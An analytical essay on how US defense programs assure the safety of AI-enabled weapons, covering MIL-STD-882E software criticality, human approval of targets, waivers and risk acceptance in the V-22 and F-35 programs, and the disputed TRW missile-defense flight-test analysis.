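The standard's list of controls has no separate entry for human approval. A lock that stops the weapon from firing until someone presses a button counts as an engineered feature. Whether the person presses it only for the right targets depends mostly on procedures and training, which are the least effective kind of control. Programs "should" avoid relying only on this kind of control for catastrophic and critical hazards, but the standard does not forbid it.

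A second appendix, also nonbinding, gives the operator more weight. It grades a software defect by how many safeguards remain to prevent it from causing a catastrophe, and it counts a "human action" the same as an independent interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action until certain conditions hold. The risk is Serious with one such safeguard left, Medium with two and Low with three. But the appendix's standard of evidence is less strict for people than for equipment. Programs verify hardware by analysis, inspection, demonstration and test, while the corresponding entry for operators is technical manuals and training. The appendix lists operator tests and demonstrations among typical safety activities, but it has no scale for how demanding they should be.

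### Five categories of software control

Engineers can often estimate how often a valve will fail from the record of similar valves. Most military software is written for one application and has no such record. The Department of Defense therefore grades software by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has:

- **Category 1, autonomous:** The software controls potentially hazardous equipment, and nobody can detect a problem and intervene in time.
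- **Category 2, semi-autonomous:** The software controls the equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene. This category also covers displays that tell an operator to take a predetermined action immediately.
- **Category 3, redundant fault tolerant:** The software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or it supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards must cover each hazardous condition.
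- **Category 4, influential:** The software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- **Category 5, no safety impact:** The software neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies information that matters for safety.

"Semi-autonomous" means something different in the safety standard than in Directive 3000.09. A weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches, ready to stop it, would be autonomous under the directive but could be semi-autonomous under the standard.

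Category and severity together give the software criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the contractor must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and then test it in depth for safety. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 also drops the detailed design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. A program office can ask for more than these minimums.

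If the contractor leaves out required work, the program must record the risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 or Low for index 4. The program manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk.

### One wrong strike, graded twice

Suppose the invented targeting aid, which searches drone video for enemy vehicles, mistakes a family's truck for a military vehicle, and a weapon destroys the truck, killing civilians. This is a mishap because nobody meant to kill civilians, and the deaths make it catastrophic. If a commander had known about the family and ordered the strike anyway, the deaths would not have been unintentional, and the standard's process for mishaps would not apply in the same way.

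In the first version, the software selects the truck and fires by itself. Nobody can intervene, so this is category 1 and the index is 1. Suppose the program office adds an abort button and enough time for an operator to use it. The software moves to category 2, but the index for a catastrophic hazard is still 1, so having an operator supervise does not reduce the contractor's work.

In the second version, the software proposes the truck as a target and waits for a person to approve the strike. If the other safeguards are in place, this is category 3 and the index becomes 2. The contractor no longer has to analyze the code for safety, even though the part that recognizes vehicles may be identical in both versions.

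A contractor might go further and argue that the aid only provides information, which would make it category 4 and bring the index down to 3. The standard's wording weakens this argument, because category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. But the contractor could cite the matrix, which includes an entry for category 4 software with a catastrophic hazard.

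| What the software does | Category | Index | Analysis required before testing | Risk recorded if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires by itself | 1 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
| Fires unless the operator aborts | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
| Waits for approval | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | Serious |
| Counts as information only | 4 | 3 | Requirements, architecture | Medium |

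The last column affects who decides whether the work can be skipped. Under the assignments in force in 2012, skipping it at index 1 required the service's acquisition executive to sign and the users' representative to agree. At index 3, the program manager, who is also responsible for the schedule, could accept the risk without the representative's formal agreement.

### What must be true of the operator

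Placing the software in category 3 is reasonable if the operator is a real safeguard. The standard requires independent safeguards for each hazardous condition but does not explain how to check a person's independence. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) found no method in the standard or its supporting guides for assigning the categories, and proposed one in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*. Their method starts every top-level function in category 1 and moves it to a less demanding category only if the design fits.

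Tran and colleagues count controllers as independent when they receive data from different sources, make their own decisions, take their own actions, and are built separately and operate and fail independently. Human actions can qualify, but not when the operator sees only the picture and the record that the software has chosen, because both then rely on the same data. If the record is out of date, it misleads both the software and the operator. A live view from another aircraft, or a call to someone watching the road, would give the operator a better chance of noticing the error.

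For software that needs a person's approval before it acts, though, Tran and colleagues focus on a narrower failure, in which the software acts without approval. A contractor could prevent this with a reliable lock, but the operator might still approve everything, so the lock is no evidence that the approvals are sound.

The risk grade can depend on how many errors the operator catches. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in every 100 targets the aid proposes is wrong. If the aid fired by itself, a wrong strike would be probable and the risk High. An operator who caught 95 percent of the errors would reduce wrong strikes to one in 2,000, which is remote, and the risk would fall to Serious. An operator who caught 80 percent would leave one in 500, which is occasional, and the risk would still be High. The operator has to catch more than 90 percent to lower the grade. This calculation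 also assumes that the operator and the software make unrelated mistakes, but a blurry image could mislead both.

*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide written by the military services' software safety authorities, recommends a harsher assumption. It covers fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a mishap. When engineers use a fault tree with numbers to study a design, they should set the probability of software failure to one, to show how much the design depends on the software. If every proposal is wrong, an operator who misses 5 percent of them lets through one wrong strike for every 20 proposals. The risk is High again, and the operator would have to miss fewer than one in 1,000 to bring it down to Serious.

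The operator also needs enough time to check and the authority to refuse. People tend to over-trust automated advice, so a catch rate from a short, calm trial may be too optimistic. The approval step also has to stay in place. If a commander later switches on an automatic mode, software that the contractor analyzed to index 2 will do a job that calls for index 1. The program office must review such changes after fielding, but only if somebody reports them.

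It is still reasonable to give human approval some credit, because code analysis is expensive and a competent independent check makes a software defect less dangerous. But the contractor can get that credit from the design alone, before anyone has measured how well operators perform. A program office could avoid this by keeping the aid at index 1 until trials with realistic errors show that operators catch enough of them.

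### Applying the standard to machine learning

The analysis tasks work best on software whose rules someone wrote. An engineer can read the code that releases a weapon and look for a path that bypasses the approval step. But an engineer who reads the code that runs a neural network learns little about which trucks it will misidentify, because that depends on what the network learned from its training data. For the vehicle recognizer, the difference between index 1 and index 2 may therefore matter less than the matrix implies, and even the full set of tasks could miss the main hazard.

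Testers can at least measure the recognizer's error rate on a set of images, which is rarely possible with conventional software. But that rate applies only to conditions like those in the images. A recognizer tested on summer roads may do much worse in snow, or against an enemy who has started using civilian trucks.

A 2024 briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command described current safety requirements as "likely not adapted to AI-enabled systems" (Mutuel, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*). The office had begun revising its own regulation, including the criteria for severity, software control and rigor. The briefing also listed AI and machine learning among the planned topics for 882F. The office's concerns included whether the training data cover the relevant hazards and whether the models used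 for testing are independent of those used for training. The units that receive an AI system would also have to monitor it.

In the meantime, Mutuel recommended supplementing the usual hazard analysis with system theoretic process analysis. Analysts map who or what controls each part of an operation. For every control action, they ask what happens if someone omits it, performs it when it is unsafe, gets the timing wrong, or continues it for too long or not long enough. For the targeting aid, one such action is "approve the target." An operator might approve a real military vehicle that then drives into a market before the weapon arrives. No component has failed, so a search for component failures could easily miss this hazard. The office tried the technique on the Army's planned family of new helicopters and found missing interfaces between systems. The technique produces requirements and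 test cases but not the missing probabilities. Mutuel called it an avenue but "not a complete solution."

Researchers have proposed larger changes. Devoid and Middendorf argue in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* that learned components need a specialized safety process. Jin (2025) proposes a claims-based assurance framework for the Pentagon, in which a program states its claims about a system and backs each one with evidence. *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, an AcqNotes reference page on defense acquisition, says programs are already expected to assess AI hazards as part of system safety. Programs have to work out much of the method for these assessments themselves.

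### The case for the standard

Despite these weaknesses, the standard makes it harder to ignore a hazard. The program must keep a log of each known hazard, the measures chosen to control it, the evidence that they work, and who accepted the remaining risk. Both the contractor and the government have access to the log. The government also keeps the documents supporting each acceptance for the life of the system, so an investigator can later establish what the official who accepted the risk knew.

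Other standards do not necessarily offer this. The Pentagon's working group identified 31 possible replacements and found only one, the commercial standard GEIA-STD-0010, worth a full evaluation. Hales reported that the group rejected it, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard.

The *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook*, a guide for the military services, says that a program manager may overrule the system safety manager, but should document the decision and inform everyone affected. It also says that accepting a risk generally leads to a warning or a procedural work-around, and that the user is the one exposed to the danger. The operator must then manage a hazard that the designers did not remove. Officials can also leave an accepted risk in place for years, as they did with the V-22 aircraft.

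The standard already gives a program office grounds to demand better evidence about operators. Its binding section requires programs to validate the effectiveness of every measure they select to reduce a risk. If human approval is one of those measures, a training manual is weak evidence that it works. The office can ask for trials that measure how often operators reject a wrong target, and show the results to the official who has to sign off.

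## How requirements are tailored, waived and accepted as risks

A weapon can reach troops without meeting a safety or ethics requirement even though nobody has broken a rule. Officials may have left the requirement out of the contract, excused the program from it, rated the failure as less serious, or accepted the hazard. Large programs need all four powers and often use them for good reasons.

### Four ways to shrink a requirement

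Suppose the program office for the invented targeting aid wants operators to reject at least 95 percent of false targets, but trained operators reject only 88 percent.

If the office tailored this requirement out before signing the contract, the contractor had no duty to run the trial, and the 88 percent figure may not exist. Some tailoring is unavoidable, because a standard that covers missiles, ships and software includes tasks that don't apply to all of them. But an office can also tailor out a task merely because it is expensive.

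If the requirement is in the contract, the office can seek a waiver, acknowledging that the requirement applies and that the product does not meet it. A good waiver includes the reason, an expiry date, and the measures that will protect people in the meantime. Without an expiry date, a waiver meant to be temporary can remain in force for as long as the weapon is in use.

Officials can also reclassify a hazard to a lower risk level. If one in every 100 proposed targets is wrong and operators miss 12 percent of those, about 0.12 percent of proposals lead to a wrong strike. The safety standard's example matrix rates a catastrophic hazard with that probability as High risk. If the engineers revise their estimate of the error rate to one in 200 without improving the product, the figure falls to 0.06 percent and the risk becomes Serious, so a less senior official can accept it. The revision is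 proper if new trials support it.

Finally, an official can accept the risk as it stands. The hazard then stays in the program's log with a signature beside it.

| Method | Who decides | What record remains | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | Program office, sometimes on the contractor's proposal | The contract, and perhaps a note of the reasons | Program office and contractor |
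| Waiver | The official named in the rule, or a superior | A signed permission | The program and the approving office; Congress in some cases |
| Reclassification | Program engineers or a review board | The new grade, and perhaps minutes | The program, the services and testers |
| Risk acceptance | An official whose rank depends on the risk level | A signed acceptance in the hazard log | Program office, contractor and, for higher risks, a users' representative |

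A waiver or risk acceptance gives an investigator a name and a date. But to discover that someone tailored out a requirement, the investigator has to compare the contract with the standard. This is even harder with other transaction agreements, because they start with few standard clauses.

The last column need not include the weapon's operators. A users' representative may sign for them, but the operators learn of the hazard only if someone tells them.

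### The Perry memorandum and the SBIRS satellites

Until June 1994, a defense program manager needed permission to drop a detailed military standard. Defense Secretary William Perry reversed that default across the department in his memorandum *Specifications & Standards: A New Way of Doing Business*. He directed programs to state the performance they needed and let contractors decide how to achieve it. Where that was impractical, programs were to use a commercial standard. They could use a detailed military standard only as a last resort and with a waiver.

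Perry had good reasons. Military specifications raised prices and kept out commercial companies, whose electronics were often better than the military's. The safety standard remained in force, but its 2000 edition left out the detailed task descriptions, which the 2012 edition restored.

Some programs went further and gave the contractor "total system performance responsibility". The contractor was responsible for making the whole system work, and the government supervised the work less. The Air Force took this approach when it hired Lockheed Martin in 1996 for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a set of missile-warning satellites.

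By late 2001 the Air Force expected costs to grow by more than $2 billion. An independent review, whose findings GAO summarized in 2003, concluded that the program had entered detailed design too early, that nobody had understood the requirements well enough, and that management had broken down. The Air Force then removed total system responsibility from the contract and increased its own oversight. In 2003 another official panel, led by former Martin Marietta president Thomas Young, found that the government's ability to manage space programs had seriously eroded. The program's first dedicated high-orbit satellite launched in May 2011, about nine years late.

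Immature technology and poorly understood requirements would have hurt the program under any contract, so these reviews do not show that the contract terms alone caused the trouble. But a buyer that has withdrawn its engineers is likely to notice such problems late.

The government was also losing staff who could have checked contractors' work. Congress ordered cuts from 1989 onward that shrank the defense acquisition workforce by about half, according to Tillipman and Schooner's *Institutional Amnesia And The Neglect Of The Federal Acquisition Workforce*. GAO later criticized the department for cutting without a clear strategy to avoid the damage. Tillipman and Schooner link the losses to later failures, including the Coast Guard's Deepwater program. The department cut its staff while making their job harder, because a performance specification demands more of them than a detailed one: they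 have to judge whether an unfamiliar design will work.

### The V-22: known risks left open

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Four accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). GAO and the Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the aircraft, both published reviews of its safety in December 2025.

The Osprey program office had made 79 risk assessments since 2010 for possible failures of the airframe, engines and other parts, and had closed 45 of them by June 2025. Moldafsky explained in *Osprey Aircraft* (2026), her testimony to Congress for GAO, that "closed" means the office had completed its planned measures and accepted any remaining risk. Of the other 34, the office had identified 19 but had not yet analyzed them or responded with a fix or new procedure. It was monitoring the remaining 15 for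 trends.

Six of the 34 were hazards common to military aviation, such as bird strikes, which the program had accepted for the aircraft's whole life. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years, and 17 of them had been unresolved for six to 14 years. These figures do not show who had agreed to keep flying with each risk, or on what terms.

The Navy's review was at least as critical. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that the aircraft's catastrophic risks had gone unresolved for more than 10 years on average, compared with six for other Navy aircraft. According to the review, the aircraft's combined risk had been growing since it entered service, and the program office had not made fixes promptly. Defense One (2025) reported that known risks had led to catastrophic outcomes in five of 12 accidents and that only the F-35 had more unresolved catastrophic risks.

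One of those known risks involved the gearbox that drives the rotors. Eight people died in November 2023 when a gearbox failed and an Air Force V-22 crashed off Japan. According to engineering reports, a gear had probably cracked at an inclusion, a flaw that weakens the metal. Risk assessments that the Navy had not made public showed that it had known about the danger from inclusions for more than a decade, The Air Current reported.

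Moldafsky told Congress that the accident investigation found the program office had not communicated the findings of its earlier gearbox assessments. The services therefore had less chance to change their guidance and training in response, and the crew had never heard of the assessments. The services also held no joint conference on aircraft knowledge and emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025.

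Repairs will take several more years. The Navy's review set a target of 2033 for the gearbox work, which includes vibration monitoring and gears made from cleaner metal, and 2034 for a redesigned input quill, another drive component (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2025). Officials told GAO that the engineering was difficult, funding priorities had shifted, and the three services had trouble taking aircraft out of use for the work.

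The program's scope excluded other hazards. Units had named overworked maintainers and inexperienced crews among their top safety problems. The program office treated these as outside its process because each service manages its own people, so nobody formally analyzed them as risks to the aircraft. Yet human error accounted for 138 of the 242 causes that investigators reported for serious accidents, and equipment failure for 73.

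SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025) objects that GAO separates the aircraft's risks too sharply from maintenance and training problems, and that it blames "the Osprey" for accidents with quite different causes. This is a fair warning about comparing accident rates, but it does not explain why a typical risk assessment stayed unresolved for nine years. The Navy maintains that the aircraft is safe to fly with its current controls, and its air systems commander said in USAFE's *NAVAIR releases V-22 comprehensive review findings* that his staff had action plans for the deficiencies. The department accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed every one as open in July 2026.

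### The F-35: deficiencies moved to a lower category

The F-35 program sorts known faults into Category 1, which could jeopardize safety, security or another critical requirement, and Category 2, which could impede a mission. GAO reported in June 2018 that 111 Category 1 faults and 855 Category 2 faults were open that January. It recommended that the program resolve the critical faults before full-rate production. The program was then finishing development and preparing for formal operational tests, so it had a strong reason to shorten the Category 1 list.

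Two months later the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described a document it had obtained from a June meeting of the program's deficiency review board. The group reported that officials had moved serious faults from Category 1 to Category 2 instead of fixing them. One of these faults left pilots unable to confirm a weapon's target data before firing.

The program office defends changing a fault's category by saying that the services take part in the grading and that a fault can become less serious once crews have an acceptable workaround. The second point can be true, since a pilot who can read the coordinates back to someone on the ground is less likely to hit the wrong place. But the workaround relies on procedure, which the safety standard ranks among the least effective controls, and it may fail when the radio is jammed or the pilot is busy.

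Regrading also makes the totals misleading. The Category 1 count falls whether engineers repair a fault or a board lowers its grade. The program could avoid this by reporting repairs and regradings separately and recording what had changed each time it lowered a grade, such as a tested workaround or new data.

### The Barrier Removal Board

V-22 and F-35 officials made their decisions one hazard or fault at a time. The Department of War (2026) has since created a body that can waive requirements across its AI programs. Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 9 strategy memorandum calls for eliminating "blockers" to rapid experimentation and fielding. It lists data sharing, contracting, hiring, security authorizations, and testing and certification as areas to search for them.

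The under secretary for research and engineering is to run a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one that does not come from an act of Congress. The board can also pass other obstacles upward for immediate resolution. On its face, "non-statutory" could cover most of the safeguards described so far, including the department's AI principles, the safety standard where policy or a contract calls for it, and the review procedure in Directive 3000.09, which has its own waiver rule. Nothing public shows that the board has waived any of these.

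Most of the memorandum's deadlines apply to people who might cause delays. An official who refuses a data request from the chief digital and AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. The office must arrange for new AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and must track and rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. The memorandum states, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It also requires AI contracts to include "any lawful use" language.

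The memorandum does not specify what record the board must keep, who must see it, or when a waiver expires. Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, interviewed Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. Tillipman noted that the memorandum does not mention compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace those the board waives. She expected contractors to face pressure to shorten their schedules, and asked which testing, documentation and certification baselines would survive.

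Tillipman argues more broadly that the power to waive requirements is growing while the staff who could use it well are disappearing. Someone who waives a test should know what the test would have caught. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, without a plan to review the effect, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. That figure covers all civilian jobs, so by itself it is weak evidence about oversight.

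In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the central office for operational testing cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The office also lost nearly all its senior civilian posts, which GAO said had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs (quoted by the Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

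As of February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That month, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

None of this proves that a waiver has caused harm. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes at the testing office reduced its capacity but also streamlined some processes. Some programs left the office's list because they had finished testing or the services had canceled them. GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a case. Such a case would be hard to find because the office that would have documented the shortcomings has shrunk.

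A program can also avoid central testing without a waiver by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding that falls outside the testing office's formal mandate. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use this route to get around tests that the law requires elsewhere. Congress can also change the statutes. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, criticized a 2025 defense bill that would have cut back testing requirements.

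### When a waiver is justified

A requirement can lead to deaths by keeping useful equipment from people who need it. If a unit is losing vehicles to drones every week, an imperfect jammer now may be much better than a fully tested one in two years. Hegseth made the general argument in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A rule that delays a software update also delays any safety fix the update contains. Troops have waited a long time for a V-22 gearbox repair that everyone agrees they need.

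Some rules are also obsolete. Before software can run on a military network, officials must certify that it is secure enough. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that this can take 12 to 18 months. AI companies may have replaced a model several times by then, so the certificate would cover an outdated version. Kane and Chaudhry think the department should have removed many of the barriers it eliminated long ago. Their support carries some weight because Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

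Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, went further in an article for the Hudson Institute. He blamed thousands of internal rules for the department's slowness and welcomed the board as a way for people doing the work to report what is stopping them. Palantir sells software to the department and would gain from fewer rules, but his complaint is plausible because each office can add a check to protect itself while somebody else has to deal with the delay.

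These arguments support some waivers much better than others. Kane and Chaudhry separate two checks that a single "blocker" can combine: security certification, which determines whether the software endangers the network, and evaluation, which determines whether it does its job and how it fails. They would speed up certification with provisional approvals and continuous monitoring, but keep evaluation independent and mandatory for a targeting system. Waiving a duplicate security review may lose little information, but without the trial that would have revealed the 88 percent catch rate, the official accepting the risk has to guess how large it is.

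Speed also depends on resources that waivers cannot supply. The department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even though the board could grant waivers. Kane and Chaudhry blame shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and people who can evaluate models.

For an urgent need, the department could grant the waiver quickly and still limit it. The approval could name the official responsible, list for the receiving unit what remains untested, and expire after six months unless the program has run the missing trial. These limits would not delay a jammer for a unit under attack, and the unit's commander would know what might go wrong.

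## How tests are chosen, passed and falsified

A program can keep a test in its contract and still learn little from it. Someone can choose conditions that favor the product, leave out some results, or make results up. Some of this is legitimate, though critics tend to call all of it "rigging", and outsiders need different evidence to detect each practice.

Suppose testers show 200 false targets to operators of the invented targeting aid. The operators reject 176, or 88 percent, which is short of the required 95 percent. The program might have passed by choosing favorable conditions, such as using only false targets that look nothing like military vehicles. That is acceptable in an early trial if the test report describes the targets. Or an analyst might notice that operators did worst in the last hour, when they rejected only 24 of 40. Without that hour the score is 152 out of 160, exactly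 95 percent, and every remaining figure is accurate. Dropping the hour could be proper if the video link had failed, but it would be misleading if the operators were merely tired, because operators get tired in war too. Falsification, which is never justified, would mean reporting 190 rejections when the testers counted 176.

### Who runs the tests

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still designing the product. The contractor runs most of it, under the program office's supervision, to find faults and show that the product meets its specification. In operational testing, troops like those who will use the product try to carry out realistic missions with it. Each military service has an operational test agency separate from its program offices. In the 1980s, Congress created a central Pentagon office that approves the operational test plans for major programs and reports the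 results to the secretary of defense and Congress. Federal law bars a contractor's employees from the operational tests of major weapons, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

A contractor that never sees a failure in developmental testing is probably testing too gently. Simple conditions are useful at this stage because they make faults easier to isolate. But developmental results are misleading when someone cites them as evidence that a weapon would work in war.

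### TRW and the missing two-thirds

In the 1990s the Pentagon was developing a kill vehicle, the part of a defensive missile that collides with an enemy warhead above the atmosphere. TRW, a subcontractor first to Rockwell and then to Boeing, wrote software to distinguish the warhead from decoys. An infrared sensor measured the radiation from each object. The software reduced each signal to a few features and compared them with "reference data", the features engineers expected each kind of object to display. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

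TRW hired an engineer named Nira Schwartz in September 1995. She helped evaluate a planned addition to the software, a filter for extracting more features. In February 1996 she told TRW that the filter had failed in tests on various objects, and demanded that the company inform Rockwell and the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for payment. She later added allegations about the basic software and about TRW's reports on a flight test.

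GAO published two reviews of that test on February 28, 2002, both under the main title *Missile Defense*. One covered the test's results and limitations, and the other covered Schwartz's allegations. In the test, in June 1997, a rocket carried Boeing's sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and eight decoys, without trying to hit anything. Program officials called it an early experiment and said they had never meant it to prove that the sensor met its requirements. They decided only shortly before the test to use the data to assess TRW's software as well.

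The sensor did not cool properly, and its power supply created noise that looked like extra objects. False alarms exceeded Boeing's own limit by more than 200 to 1. Boeing had known about several of the sensor's problems and had waived most of its requirements before the flight. It could do this by itself because the government had not imposed them. The contractors' written account of the results came out in stages:

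| Date | What the contractors put in writing |
|---|---|
| August 13, 1997 | The software distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys |
| August 22, 1997 | The test was a "success" and the sensor "excellent", but it ran warm, picked up noise and raised many false alarms |
| December 11, 1997 | The sensor detected objects less reliably than expected, and one object's rank rose sharply near the end |
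| April 1, 1998 | The analysis behind the August claims used about one-third of the target signals |

Most of the signals TRW left out came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and the recording had gaps. TRW explained that such gaps would make its software lose track of all the objects and start again, so Boeing concentrated on the steadier part of the recording. This is technically plausible, although a sensor in a real attack might have the same gaps.

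The contractors also left out the last seconds of the recording. Schwartz alleged that they did so because the software had begun to choose a decoy. Outside reviewers accepted that TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that the cut came several seconds earlier. Boeing said the seconds were left out because the signals blurred as the sensor flew past the objects, which would not happen to a kill vehicle heading toward them. GAO could not confirm that the analysis had included all the unblurred signals. The April addendum covered a few of the missing seconds, during which one decoy rose in rank but the warhead still ranked first. GAO could not determine whether another object would have overtaken the warhead in the remaining seconds.

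By December 1997 TRW had also changed the model that generated the reference data, and with the new data the warhead's importance increased. The change may have corrected a real error, but engineers who adjust their expectations after seeing the results need a new test to show that the adjustment works. TRW's software was never tested in an interception attempt. Boeing became the program's lead integrator in 1998 and chose a kill vehicle from Raytheon, a competitor. The Pentagon stopped funding Boeing's own kill vehicle in 2000.

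### What the reviewers could check

Two groups evaluated the software while federal investigators looked into Schwartz's claims. Nichols Research, a company that helped the project office supervise the contractors, read the code line by line and ran 48 simulated attacks, and the software met its requirement in 45 of them. But GAO reported that Nichols had given the software perfect reference data, which described in advance the features the warhead and decoys would display. The simulated decoys were also simpler than the ones in the flight test, because the contract required the software to handle only simple threats. Nichols had also planned to run the software on the real flight data, which its engineers said would take two weeks once they had all the necessary information. It never did, citing limited resources.

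An investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the program office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, an existing advisory group. Its five reviewers came from three federally funded research centers, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They wrote their own version of the software's main functions and got essentially the same result as TRW. But they started from the same third of the signals, which Boeing and TRW had already processed, and built their reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. They could therefore detect a mistake in TRW's calculations, but not one in the choice or preparation of its data. One reviewer defended this by pointing out that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data. GAO concluded that neither group had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim, and GAO lacked the resources to rerun the analysis itself.

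Both groups agreed on a more basic weakness. The engineering team called the software fragile because it was unlikely to work well unless the reference data closely matched what the sensor saw. For the flight test, engineers knew which decoys were aboard. An enemy would have good reason to hide that information, and even a familiar decoy may not behave as expected. One balloon in the 1997 test inflated only partly and drifted out of position. The software's success was therefore evidence that it could recognize objects already described in its reference data, which is much easier than recognizing objects launched by an enemy.

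The evidence on Schwartz's original complaint is mixed. In 1996 Nichols found that the filter needed a great deal of advance knowledge about a signal and was unlikely to improve the software. Nichols had worked out the design from documents, without speaking to TRW's engineers. Once it could speak to them, Nichols added several preliminary filters, and in 1998 the new version performed well against the simple near-term threat, though Nichols's engineers admitted that they did not fully understand why. TRW had already dropped the filter in October 1996, saying that the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it.

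The program then made its tests easier. Officials had planned to use the same nine objects in the first two interception attempts, but flew only the mock warhead and one large balloon. An expert panel had advised them to show that they could hit a simple target before adding decoys. That advice was sensible engineering, and officials made the choice openly. But Raytheon wanted to keep all nine objects, and a senior program official objected that the system needed a fuller test.

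The simplification became misleading after a successful interception in July 2001, when some supporters cited the results to argue that the technology was ready to deploy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessment* replied that the tests' limitations might suit an early stage of development, but that the tests gave little information about how the system would perform in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's operational test director had made 50 recommendations for the test program in August 2000. GAO's later review, *Missile Defense*, reported that the agency in charge was following most of the recommendations on flight testing but would not complete many of the actions before it began fielding the system in September 2004.

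### How the lawsuit ended, and two readings of the case

The Justice Department investigated until March 1999 and decided not to join Schwartz's suit. It relied mainly on the two technical reviews. It also considered a letter in which the Army command that held the contract pointed out that a research contract of this kind required only the contractor's "best efforts". On that view, TRW could bill the government for software that did not work, as long as it had tried to make it work. An Army legal office also recommended against joining the suit, but its officials later remembered very little about why.

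Schwartz continued alone, and her suit ended without a trial. In early 2003 the Justice Department moved to dismiss it, arguing that it would expose state secrets. Congressman Howard Berman and Senator Grassley objected that GAO had already published an unclassified account, so a court could hear at least some of the allegations (Berman's office, *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets*, 2003). Schwartz also sued Raytheon, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that case for a similar reason in *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005). The government has used the state secrets privilege in a significant number of suits against contractors (Congressional Research Service, 2011).

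In the contractors' defense, TRW and Boeing put the unfavorable facts in writing within ten months of the flight, and two groups of specialists judged the software sound. GAO found that the reports together allowed the project office to understand the key results and limitations. TRW denied improperly manipulating the data. *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007), a later Pentagon inquiry, examined misconduct charges against two of the reviewers. It found the charges unsubstantiated, according to MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges*.

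The charges had come from Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who analyzed the flight test himself and told the White House in 2000 that the contractors had misrepresented it. *Ensuring Scientific Integrity in Weapons Systems Development*, a page by his group, MIT's Science, Technology and Global Security Working Group, maintains that his work confirmed Schwartz's claim of falsified results. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2007), reported Godfrey's reply that Postol had judged the reviewers from a redacted copy of their study. Postol had argued that public information was enough for an investigation. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the complete study was classified and even MIT could not use it in its own inquiry.

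The most serious criticism came from inside GAO. Subrata Ghoshroy, the lead technical analyst on its team, wrote to Berman in December 2005 that GAO had cleared the contractors despite compelling evidence against them. By Ghoshroy's (2005) account, Berman had asked whether TRW or anyone else had falsified or covered up test data, but GAO's lawyers steered the team away from this question and toward whether the contractors had disclosed the key results and limitations. The project office said they had done so orally in late August 1997. Ghoshroy thought that meeting probably never happened. He wrote that the contractors had no record or memory of it, and that the official who described it had been meeting with investigators on one suggested date.

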